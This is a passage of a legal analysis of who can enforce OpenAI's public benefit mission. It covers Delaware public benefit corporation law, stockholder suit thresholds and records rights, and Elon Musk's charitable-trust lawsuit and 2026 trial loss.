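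The deal would raise the two funds' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Investors with more than half of MPower's stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the common stock but lost before trial, having conceded that the committee's members were disinterested.

Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, point out that the plaintiffs challenged only the committee's search for a better offer, not how it had weighed MPower's mission or the people affected. The decision therefore concerns investors who wanted more money, and no Delaware court appears to have decided a claim that directors gave a public benefit too little weight. Not For Private Gain (2025) found no reported case in which stockholders enforced a company's public benefit.

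The ruling does give the company's directors more room to protect the mission. Under a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for stockholders. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they must balance price against other interests. OpenAI's directors could therefore turn down the highest bid if they thought the bidder would run the company recklessly.

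The judge left open whether courts should apply a stricter test than the safe harbor to such a sale and ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the court suggested MPower's committee would have passed that test too. Directors who hire independent advisers and keep good minutes are hard to sue successfully, whether they favor the mission or profit.

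### Two percent of a trillion-dollar company

Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs, individually or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national securities exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or $2 million in stock. The older version in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. The current version covers every type of action, so stockholders cannot avoid the threshold by claiming that the directors harmed them personally.

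OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, the 2% stake needed to sue is worth $25 billion, up from about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in May. The threshold is measured in shares, however, and OpenAI has not said how many are outstanding. Its certificate authorizes about 23.4 billion, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, so 2% cannot be more than about 468 million shares.

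The foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank each own well over the 2% needed to sue. Nvidia probably does too, because it agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion, which would buy about 3.5% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, but most of that was conditional, and its initial $15 billion would buy only about 1.8%. Smaller investors and employees can combine their holdings to reach 2%. If each of them owned $10 million of stock, about 1,700 would have to join the suit.

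### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reports that Altman later said the listing would not happen that year. Once the shares are trading, the minimum will fall from $25 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 0.00016% of OpenAI's stock. The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million, because 2% of such a company is worth more than $2 million.

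| Holder | Approximate stake | Meets the threshold now? | Meets it after a listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | 22–26% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Up to 27% | Yes | Yes |
| SoftBank | 13% | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Up to 3.5% | Probably | Yes |
| Former employee with $10 million of stock | 0.0008% | Only with about 2,500 similar holders | Yes |
| Campaign group or rival with $2 million to spend | 0.00016% | No | Yes, but only for later decisions |

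Before a listing, a campaign group cannot buy shares freely, because private companies usually control who may own their stock. After a listing, it could buy them through a broker. The group could sell its $2 million of shares when the case ended, and would lose money on them only if the price had fallen. Two thousand supporters with $1,000 of stock each could also sue together.

Stockholders could not bring a derivative suit over decisions made before they bought their shares. Section 327 of the corporation law requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong, or to have received it later by operation of law, for example by inheritance. A group that bought shares in March could therefore challenge a product launch in June but not one in January. It would also have to keep some of its stock until the case ended.

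Existing small stockholders would benefit more from a listing. Section 367 measures their holding on the day they sue, not on the day of the decision. A former employee with $3 million of stock could not challenge a 2026 board decision alone that year, but could after a listing in 2027. Delaware courts generally allow about three years for such claims, so a listing could expose directors to suits over decisions that almost nobody could challenge at the time.

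After a listing, a competitor could buy $2 million of stock and sue OpenAI as a stockholder. That includes Musk, who has already sued as a donor. The company would have good grounds to object, because someone who brings a derivative suit must fairly represent the other stockholders. In *Youngman v. Tahmoush* (1983), the Court of Chancery said that judges should consider whether a plaintiff has conflicting economic interests or is acting out of vindictiveness. A rival that asked a judge to halt OpenAI's best-selling model would probably fail that test, but a small investor who shared the rival's aims and did not compete with OpenAI might pass.

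### Getting past the board

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder must first ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile. In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that asking is futile if at least half the directors cannot judge the claim fairly. Directors cannot do so if they gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or are not independent of someone in either position.

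The limits on liability make futility harder to show in a balancing case. Directors who will probably never have to pay damages have little personal reason to block the suit, so a plaintiff would need to point to their outside interests. If the company's board consists of the nine directors it shares with the foundation, five of them would need a disqualifying interest in the challenged decision. A director's large stake in a chipmaker might count if the board had voted to buy that company's chips, but running a bank that uses ChatGPT probably would not.

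Asking the board first is rarely better. A stockholder who asks concedes that the directors are independent enough to consider the request, and judges usually respect an informed refusal. If the directors refused to sue themselves over advertising in ChatGPT, their refusal would probably end the case.

Stockholders can avoid this requirement by suing directly, but only over harm to themselves rather than to the company. Neglect of the mission fits neither category well, because it mainly harms the public. A suit asking the court to order directors to follow the certificate of incorporation would be more likely to count as direct, because Delaware courts treat the certificate as a contract that includes the stockholders. Stockholders suing directly to enforce the balancing duty would still have to meet the ownership threshold.

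### Access to company records

Stockholders need evidence before they sue, because judges dismiss vague complaints before plaintiffs can question directors or demand their emails. The law firm Akerman notes that the judge in the MPower case repeatedly stressed that the plaintiffs had not obtained the company's records. Section 220 of the corporation law lets any stockholder, even one with a single share, request records for a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The stockholder needs some credible reason for the suspicion, and a reliable news report can be enough.

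In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the company records that stockholders can get. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. The standard list includes board and committee minutes, the materials directors received before they acted, recent financial statements, and the questionnaires in which directors disclose outside ties. It generally excludes emails and chat messages. A court can order the company to produce more if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are essential.

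These limits would weaken a case about the mission. If managers had discussed rushing a model out to meet a sales target, the evidence would probably be in their messages, not the minutes. Lawyers also help write the minutes with later lawsuits in mind. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record that they considered each of the three interests. That is sound advice, but careless directors could copy the same wording into their minutes.

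Stockholders would find it even harder to get records of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, because section 220 entitles them to the company's records, not the foundation's. They might get a committee report if the company's board had received a copy, but probably not the committee's minutes.

The company must also send stockholders a statement every two years, and the first should arrive by late October 2027. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, the board's standards for measuring progress, factual results, and an assessment of the company's success. A board that set itself easy objectives could meet this requirement without revealing much. Section 367 restricts only suits about balancing, so a stockholder with a single share could probably sue if the company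 never sent the statement.

A listing would also improve access to information, because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their major risks and file their most important contracts. OpenAI might have to file the two unpublished contracts between it and the foundation, though it could ask to redact sensitive parts. Anyone could then read what the committee has the right to approve.

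### Waivers in investor agreements

Private companies often ask employees who receive stock to give up their inspection rights, and investors sometimes promise not to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that sophisticated investors could agree not to bring certain claims of disloyalty over a future sale of the company. Such an agreement must be specific and reasonable, and it cannot protect people who intentionally harm the company.

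OpenAI has not published its agreements with investors and employees, so outsiders cannot tell which rights, if any, they have waived. A large investor could have agreed not to sue over balancing in return for better financial terms. Such a promise would bind those who signed it, but not someone who bought shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI could put restrictions in its certificate of incorporation, but Delaware limits how far a certificate can reduce stockholders' right to sue, and buyers could read the restrictions before buying shares.

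### Does the threshold cover the safety clause?

Section 367 applies to actions to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)", but the safety clause forbids balancing. No court has decided whether stockholders must own 2% of the company to enforce such a clause.

A small stockholder would argue that the ownership threshold does not apply because the suit would enforce the certificate rather than the balancing duty. The wording of section 367 supports this argument, since the legislature kept the section limited to actions about balancing even when it extended it to every type of action. In the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also described the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", which applies to ordinary corporations too and has no such threshold.

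If this argument is right, the directors would also lose the special protections of section 365, because these apply only to decisions that involve balancing. Courts would still defer to the directors' honest judgment about whether a model was safe for humanity. But they would have little reason to defer to directors who knew that the certificate barred them from considering lost sales and considered them anyway. Delaware courts treat a knowing violation of such a duty as bad faith, so those directors might have to pay damages. That risk would also make it easier for a stockholder to show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

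The directors' lawyers would answer that section 365(a) is mandatory, so a certificate cannot repeal it. On this view, the safety clause tells directors how to balance, by giving the mission all the weight when safety is at stake. A suit over the clause would then be a suit to enforce section 365(a), and the plaintiffs would need the full 2% of shares. The lawyers could add that the legislature created the threshold to stop people with a few shares from suing over a company's social goals, and that it would be strange for a company to face more of these suits because it had made a stronger promise.

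The small stockholder has the better argument. An order to ignore two of three interests is hard to describe as a way of balancing them, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a limit on lawsuits beyond its wording. But the argument is risky for supporters of the mission, because if the safety clause conflicts with section 365(a), an investor who wanted more profit could claim that the clause is invalid, since a certificate cannot contradict Delaware law.

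The best reply to that investor is that section 365(a) governs how the board manages the business as a whole, so directors can put the mission first on safety questions and still balance all three interests across the company. The two attorneys general also insisted on the clause, and Delaware's attorney general would have good reason to defend it in court.

Even if the threshold does not cover the safety clause, the company could argue that a particular dispute was about ordinary business. Suppose a stockholder with ten shares sued because the company had switched to a cheaper model that was harder to monitor. The directors could call the switch a decision about costs and ask the judge to dismiss the case because the stockholder held less than 2% of the stock. The judge might have to classify the decision before the stockholder had seen any emails about it. An investor with 2%, or with $2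 million of stock after a listing, could avoid the problem by bringing both claims.

### Why large investors would rather sue for profit

The investors who can sue today would usually lose money by winning a case to enforce the mission. If delaying a dangerous model by six months cost the company $1 billion, Microsoft's share of the loss would be up to $270 million and SoftBank's about $130 million. Most of the benefit would go to people who own no OpenAI stock. These investors could avoid their losses by suing to prevent the delay instead.

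Minority stockholders would be more likely to sue if the company gave up profit for the mission. For example, the board might keep advertising out of ChatGPT to protect users' privacy, or spend billions of dollars on safety research with no commercial use. But the safe harbor would protect the directors in the first case if they had made an informed decision, and the safety clause would probably protect them in the second. The MPower plaintiffs lost even with a more ordinary complaint, about a deal that would leave them with much smaller stakes.

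Large investors also have easier ways than suing to get what they want. They can refuse to invest in the next funding round, demand better terms in a commercial contract or, if enough of them agree, vote to remove some of the directors. Because directors know this, investors can influence them without threatening to sue, so an absence of lawsuits would not show that investors had accepted the mission.

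The lawyers who usually pay for stockholder suits would have little interest in a case to enforce the mission either. They often charge nothing up front and instead take a share of what the company recovers, or a fee for the benefit they bring it. An order to stop selling a profitable product would recover nothing, and the company could argue that the order harmed it rather than benefited it. A group bringing such a case would probably need a wealthy donor or lawyers willing to work for free.

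### Stockholders who might still sue for the mission

Investors' interests come closer to the public's after a safety failure that damages the company. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The plaintiffs relied on every Delaware board's duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks.

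OpenAI's stockholders could bring a similar claim if a hacking incident led to heavy fines or drove away customers. The claim would not enforce the balancing duty, so they probably would not need a 2% stake. But it would be difficult to prove, because they would have to show that the directors had set up no real system for learning about the danger or had deliberately ignored warnings. The suit would also achieve little if the people harmed could not make OpenAI pay, because the company itself would then have lost little.

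If investors bought listed shares after misleading statements about safety, they could sue under federal securities law instead. But they would seek compensation for their own losses, and the company could comply with that law by disclosing that it was taking large risks.

Large diversified funds have a better financial reason to care about the public. A pension fund might have 2% of its money in OpenAI and the rest in other companies. A reckless launch that raised OpenAI's value by 10% would increase the fund's value by 0.2%. If the launch also reduced the value of its other investments by slightly more than 0.2%, perhaps through cyberattacks, the fund would lose money overall.

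In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a diversified investor in Meta made this argument about the harm that social media does to the wider economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors of an ordinary company must maximize that company's value, not the value of its stockholders' other investments. The argument could work better against a public benefit corporation, since its directors must also consider the people it harms. But pension and index funds rarely lead expensive lawsuits whose benefits they would share with every competitor. Many of them also own stock in Microsoft and Nvidia, which gain when OpenAI grows.

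After a listing, a campaign group would have the clearest motive to sue to enforce the mission. Activists at other companies can try to elect new directors, but only the foundation can appoint OpenAI's, so litigation might appeal to the group more than it would elsewhere. However, the group would have little inside information and would probably have to wait for a journalist or a government investigation to reveal what the board had done.

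Former employees might have both the stock and the knowledge needed to sue. Some have already signed public letters opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and those who kept their shares would have owned them when the board made the decisions they object to. Current employees know more but would risk their careers. Both groups also have much of their wealth in the company, so winning a suit could cost them money.

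OpenAI has used employees' stock to discourage criticism before. Until 2024, people who left without signing a promise not to disparage the company risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped that condition after it became public, but former employees may still owe the company a duty of confidentiality. A former employee who wanted to sue would therefore be safer requesting the board's minutes first and basing the complaint on them rather than on memories of work.

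## Elon Musk, other donors and the public

A donor to a charity usually has no more right than a stranger to sue over how the charity uses the money. Once donated, the money belongs to the charity, and the attorney general is responsible for enforcing its proper use. In 1959 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that writes influential summaries of American law, said that even the creator of a charitable trust could not enforce it. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by donors who change their minds and strangers who dislike their work.

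Courts and legislatures have since made exceptions for donors who attach terms to a gift, for people with a special interest in a charity, and for relators, who sue in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. Elon Musk tried to use all three exceptions against OpenAI. His case reached a jury trial, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

### Terms, special interests and relators

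In California, a donor's right to sue depends heavily on the terms of the gift. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic science research. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money would go to another University of California medical school. The donor sued, alleging that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. A state appeals court held that the attorney general's powers did not stop the donor from enforcing the terms of its gift. The judge in Musk's case relied on this decision in a pretrial ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

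Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the charitable assets, including a right to get them back, can also sue. They must notify the attorney general, who can join the case. A careful donor would therefore ask for a signed agreement that states the purpose of the gift and what happens if the charity abandons it. Someone who writes a check for a charity's general work has no such agreement to enforce.

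Donors have a weaker claim under Delaware law, where a gift to a charitable corporation normally becomes the corporation's own property. A donor would need clear evidence that the charity had accepted the money on trust or under a contract. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether any OpenAI donor could meet that test.

People who never gave to a charity can still sue in California if they have a special interest in it, beyond the interest everyone has in seeing charities behave well. The trustees in *Holt* had one because they were responsible for running the charity. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a California appeals court ruled that San Francisco taxpayers could not sue over the management of the city's fine arts museums. A nonprofit that the OpenAI Foundation had promised a grant might have a special interest in receiving the grant, but it would struggle to show one in the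 release of a model. Delaware starts from the same common law idea, but few decisions there address who qualifies.

A relator needs the attorney general's permission to sue, but does not need to have made a gift or have a special interest. Under California's regulations, the applicant submits a draft complaint and a statement of the facts, and the other side can respond before the attorney general decides. The relator usually pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it and can withdraw permission. Delaware does not appear to have a similar procedure for charity cases, so an applicant there would depend on Jennings's willingness to allow a suit in her name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025 to let Musk sue under its authority, which left him to sue as a donor.

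### What Musk claimed

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024. He dropped that case and filed a new one in the federal court in Oakland on 5 August 2024. The defendants were Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit entities, and Musk added Microsoft that November. His AI company, xAI, was also a plaintiff. The complaint once contained 26 claims, some about competition law, but the central one was breach of charitable trust.

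Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million in cash. The court later put the total at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Musk said he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. He argued that its leaders broke both terms when they moved the nonprofit's intellectual property and employees into a for-profit business and made a series of deals with Microsoft.

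Under California law, a charitable trust does not need a formal document, but it does need a sign that the donor intended to create it, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Musk had no written gift agreement, as *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* points out, so his lawyers had to piece the terms together from old messages. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). These messages show that Musk cared about OpenAI's structure, but they are weaker evidence that Altman accepted a condition that would bind OpenAI permanently.

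Musk asked for up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), which gives a higher figure in its headline, reports that he also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure. In April 2026 Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable foundation instead of to him, which made his case more like one an attorney general might bring. However, the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so any payment it received from the company would have reduced the value of its own stake by about a quarter of that amount.

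### The refusal to block the restructuring

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from restructuring while the case continued. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, writing that it was a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not sufficient by themselves, and she noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

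However, the judge did not approve OpenAI's plan. According to Fortune (2025), she wrote that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", meaning that fairness would favor blocking the conversion. The whole case might not have been ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, so she offered an early trial on the charity claim because of the public interest at stake. In Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, called the decision a win for Musk despite the refusal. He thought the judge had concluded that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan.

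The judge's warning probably gave the attorneys general more leverage in the negotiations that led OpenAI, two months later, to keep the nonprofit in control. But losing the injunction was a serious setback for Musk, because OpenAI completed its revised restructuring six months before the trial. A judge who sided with him would have had to undo a finished deal instead of preventing one.

### Why a donor could sue

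In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and could not prove that his gifts had a specific trust purpose. The judge rejected both arguments on 15 January 2026.

The judge gave several grounds for Musk's standing. If his gifts had created a trust, he was its settlor, the person who created it. The American Law Institute changed its position on settlors in 2012, and its current summary of trust law lets them enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI objected that California courts had not adopted the change. The judge replied that those courts regularly rely on the updated summary, and that no case required them to adopt it one provision at a time.

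She also found that Musk had a special interest in enforcing the trust, partly because he had kept a right to advise on how the money was used and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to it. Together, that interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest" also gave him standing under section 5142.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money because he had donated it through other organizations. He had used YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and donor-advised funds. These funds are accounts at organizations such as Fidelity and Vanguard that let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend charities later. The organization that holds the account legally owns the money in it.

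OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue his fund over high fees. The judge said that case was different because Pinkert had complained about the fund's own fees, while Musk was suing the charity that received his gift. She added that accepting OpenAI's argument would significantly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts, because it would prevent donors who gave through an intermediary from suing.

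In a footnote to the ruling, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the internal affairs doctrine kept section 5142 from applying to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge cited OpenAI's headquarters, activities and charitable assets in California. That reasoning could help California's attorney general if the foundation challenged his authority, or a dissenting foundation director who wanted to sue under the same section.

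No other court has to follow the ruling, which was a federal trial judge's interpretation of state law. The judge also assumed that a trust existed, without which Musk could not be a settlor, and left that question for trial. OpenAI's strongest argument was that Musk had made an ordinary gift for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. The judge answered that a gift can have a specific purpose that matches the charity's own mission, such as a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research". If other courts accept this reading, many people who gave to a charity because they liked its mission could claim to have created a trust, and charities would lose some of the protection that the old rule gave them.

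### The trial and the time limit

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were only advisory, because a judge traditionally decides claims about trusts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected their verdict, but she had said she would accept it (Michigan Public, 2026).

The first of eight questions on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had not. The judge said substantial evidence supported that finding and dismissed the claims from the bench. She had already started hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

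Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Each period began when he learned, or should have learned, the facts behind his claim, which could be later than when OpenAI first did something wrong. A claim was too late if he had known enough before its cutoff date, which is found by counting back from the date he sued OpenAI or added Microsoft. American Bazaar (2026) gives the exact cutoffs.

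| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk tells his co-founders he will stop funding OpenAI unless they commit to it as a nonprofit |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary; Musk does not reply |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| 14 September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment |
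| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cutoff for the charitable trust claim** |
| **14 November 2021** | **Cutoff for the claim against Microsoft** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

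Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. He said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft made its $10 billion deal. He had some evidence for this. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new subsidiary "should never expect a profit". The court found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap on their profits, or had told him that the nonprofit had transferred substantially all its intellectual property. In January the judge let his case go to trial on the strength of these disputes, because she had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to him.

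The jury did not have to do that, and Musk's own statements weakened his case. He had testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". In 2020, almost a year before the earliest cutoff, he publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The verdict form does not show which evidence persuaded the jurors, but it would have been hard for them to decide that he had no reason to investigate by then.

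William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the result substantive rather than technical because he thought Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt has a point that deadlines serve a purpose, since memories fade and other people invest money in the meantime. But the jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken its terms. It also did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the trust claim, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explains.

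Even if Musk had won, the jury would not have decided whether OpenAI's products benefit humanity, because his case concerned the terms of his gifts. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety. She said there might one day be a federal trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial", Law360 reports.

### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that his lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May. It is unclear whether they have since filed it. Musk's antitrust claims were still awaiting a possible second phase of the case, and a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final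 judgment on some of them. In July, xAI appealed against OpenAI in a different case, about trade secrets (*xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, MLex, 2026).

An appeal over the time limit would be difficult because the limit depends on when Musk learned of the alleged breach. That is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

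The use of an advisory jury might give Musk an argument on appeal. Shari Diamond, who researches juries at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's decision, not the jury's. That may not help Musk much, since the judge agreed with the jurors and thought the evidence substantial. If he did win, the case would probably return to Oakland for more proceedings, because no one has yet made findings about the trust itself.

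### Old gifts and new breaches

The ruling makes it very hard for Musk to bring further claims over his gifts from 2016 to 2020. Other early donors were not parties to the case, but they would face the same defense, since OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Some also have less reason to complain. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged money to the nonprofit in 2015 and then helped lead the subsidiary's first investment round.

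The attorneys general were not parties to Musk's lawsuit either, and California gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ten years to sue instead of three. Although Bonta accepted the restructuring, in principle he could still sue until 2029 over the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's assets, and Musk's delay would not count against Bonta.

A new breach would have its own deadline. If the foundation gave up its Class N stock in 2027, a donor with standing would have until about 2030 to sue, because no one could have discovered that breach in 2021. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a dispute over repeated overcharging for photocopies, the California Supreme Court held that each breach of a continuing obligation can start a new period for suing. A donor could argue by analogy that OpenAI's duties under a charitable trust continue for as long as it holds the assets.

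The October 2025 restructuring is a harder case. A donor could call it a new breach because it removed the caps on investors' profits and replaced the rule that put the mission first. OpenAI would answer that it was the last stage of a change that began in 2019, and that the deadline for suing does not restart just because an old breach still has effects. If Musk sued again, OpenAI would also say he was bringing the same case twice, because he had already asked a court to unwind the for-profit structure and lost.

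Even a donor who sued in time could enforce only the terms of the gift. Musk's alleged terms were nonprofit status and open source, neither of which requires OpenAI to be careful. If the company rushed out a dangerous model to meet a sales target, he would have to explain how that broke the promise to remain a nonprofit. The open-source term might require OpenAI to publish the model for anyone to copy.

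A new donor could set better terms. For example, a philanthropist could offer $10 million for safety testing, with a right to sue if the foundation stopped supervising the company's releases. But the foundation is already so rich that it has little reason to accept a gift that could expose it to a lawsuit.

### A competitor as enforcer

Musk had more money than any campaign group and a strong motive to continue suing after the attorney general turned him down. He paid for lawyers at two firms and an expert who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations. Few other donors would spend years suing over $38 million they could never get back.

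OpenAI says Musk sued to hurt a rival. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of harassing it through the press, his social media platform and the courts, and of making a "sham bid" for its assets. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims that August, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), though this meant only that OpenAI could try to prove them. After the January 2026 ruling, OpenAI again called the case baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

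Musk denied that he was trying to slow a competitor, but he founded xAI in 2023 and sued the following year. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed* observes that this timing did little to help him. The judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building his own for-profit AI company.

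A bad motive does not make a claim wrong, and the judge kept Musk's motives separate from the question of whether OpenAI was following its charitable purpose. The remedies are a bigger concern. Removing Altman and Brockman would have disrupted OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's xAI, whether or not it helped the public. Giving the money to charity would not have changed that. An order to make OpenAI's technology open source could have given it to xAI for free. A rival might also drop a strong case in return for a business deal. The attorney general can join a donor's suit, which provides some protection, but only if the office is prepared to do so.

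The best argument for letting Musk sue is that his case revealed evidence the public had never seen. Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, produced Brockman's private notes from 2017. In them he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit, because that would be "a lie" if OpenAI became a for-profit business three months later. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

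Some of the trial evidence was more useful for judging OpenAI's structure than anyone's character. A witness speaking for OpenAI testified that the nonprofit had moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Investors' profits had to pass a cap "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit received the rest. The trial also showed that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion, and Kolter testified that the safety committee had delayed two models. Attorneys general may have learned some of this in their confidential reviews, but campaigners could use it only after Musk's case made it public.

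Most of this evidence concerns events before the present structure existed. The judge kept safety largely out of the trial, so little of the evidence shows how the company's directors have applied the safety clause since October 2025. Discovery also gives a competitor's lawyers access to sensitive files, so courts restrict who can read them and let the parties keep some sealed. Musk's suit produced valuable information, but an attorney general could ask more relevant questions. The attorney general would not have the same duty to make the answers public.

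### Former employees, nonprofits and users

People who have no donation to enforce can still advise a court. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk's case. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company.

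The employees were more credible than Musk in one respect, because they did not own a rival company. They could also tell the court how OpenAI had used its mission to recruit people. An employee who had turned down better pay because of OpenAI's promises about its mission might have a personal claim for fraud, but that claim would be for lost wages and would not make OpenAI follow its mission. As friends of the court, the employees could not question witnesses, demand documents or appeal, and the judge could ignore their views. They also depended on Musk's case and could not control when he filed it.

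In December 2024, Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, asked to file a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. OpenAI later used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about California's AI safety bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk. Their funding was relevant to a case about a competitor's motives, but the messages about legislation were much less relevant. The legal bills might deter a small charity from supporting someone else's lawsuit.

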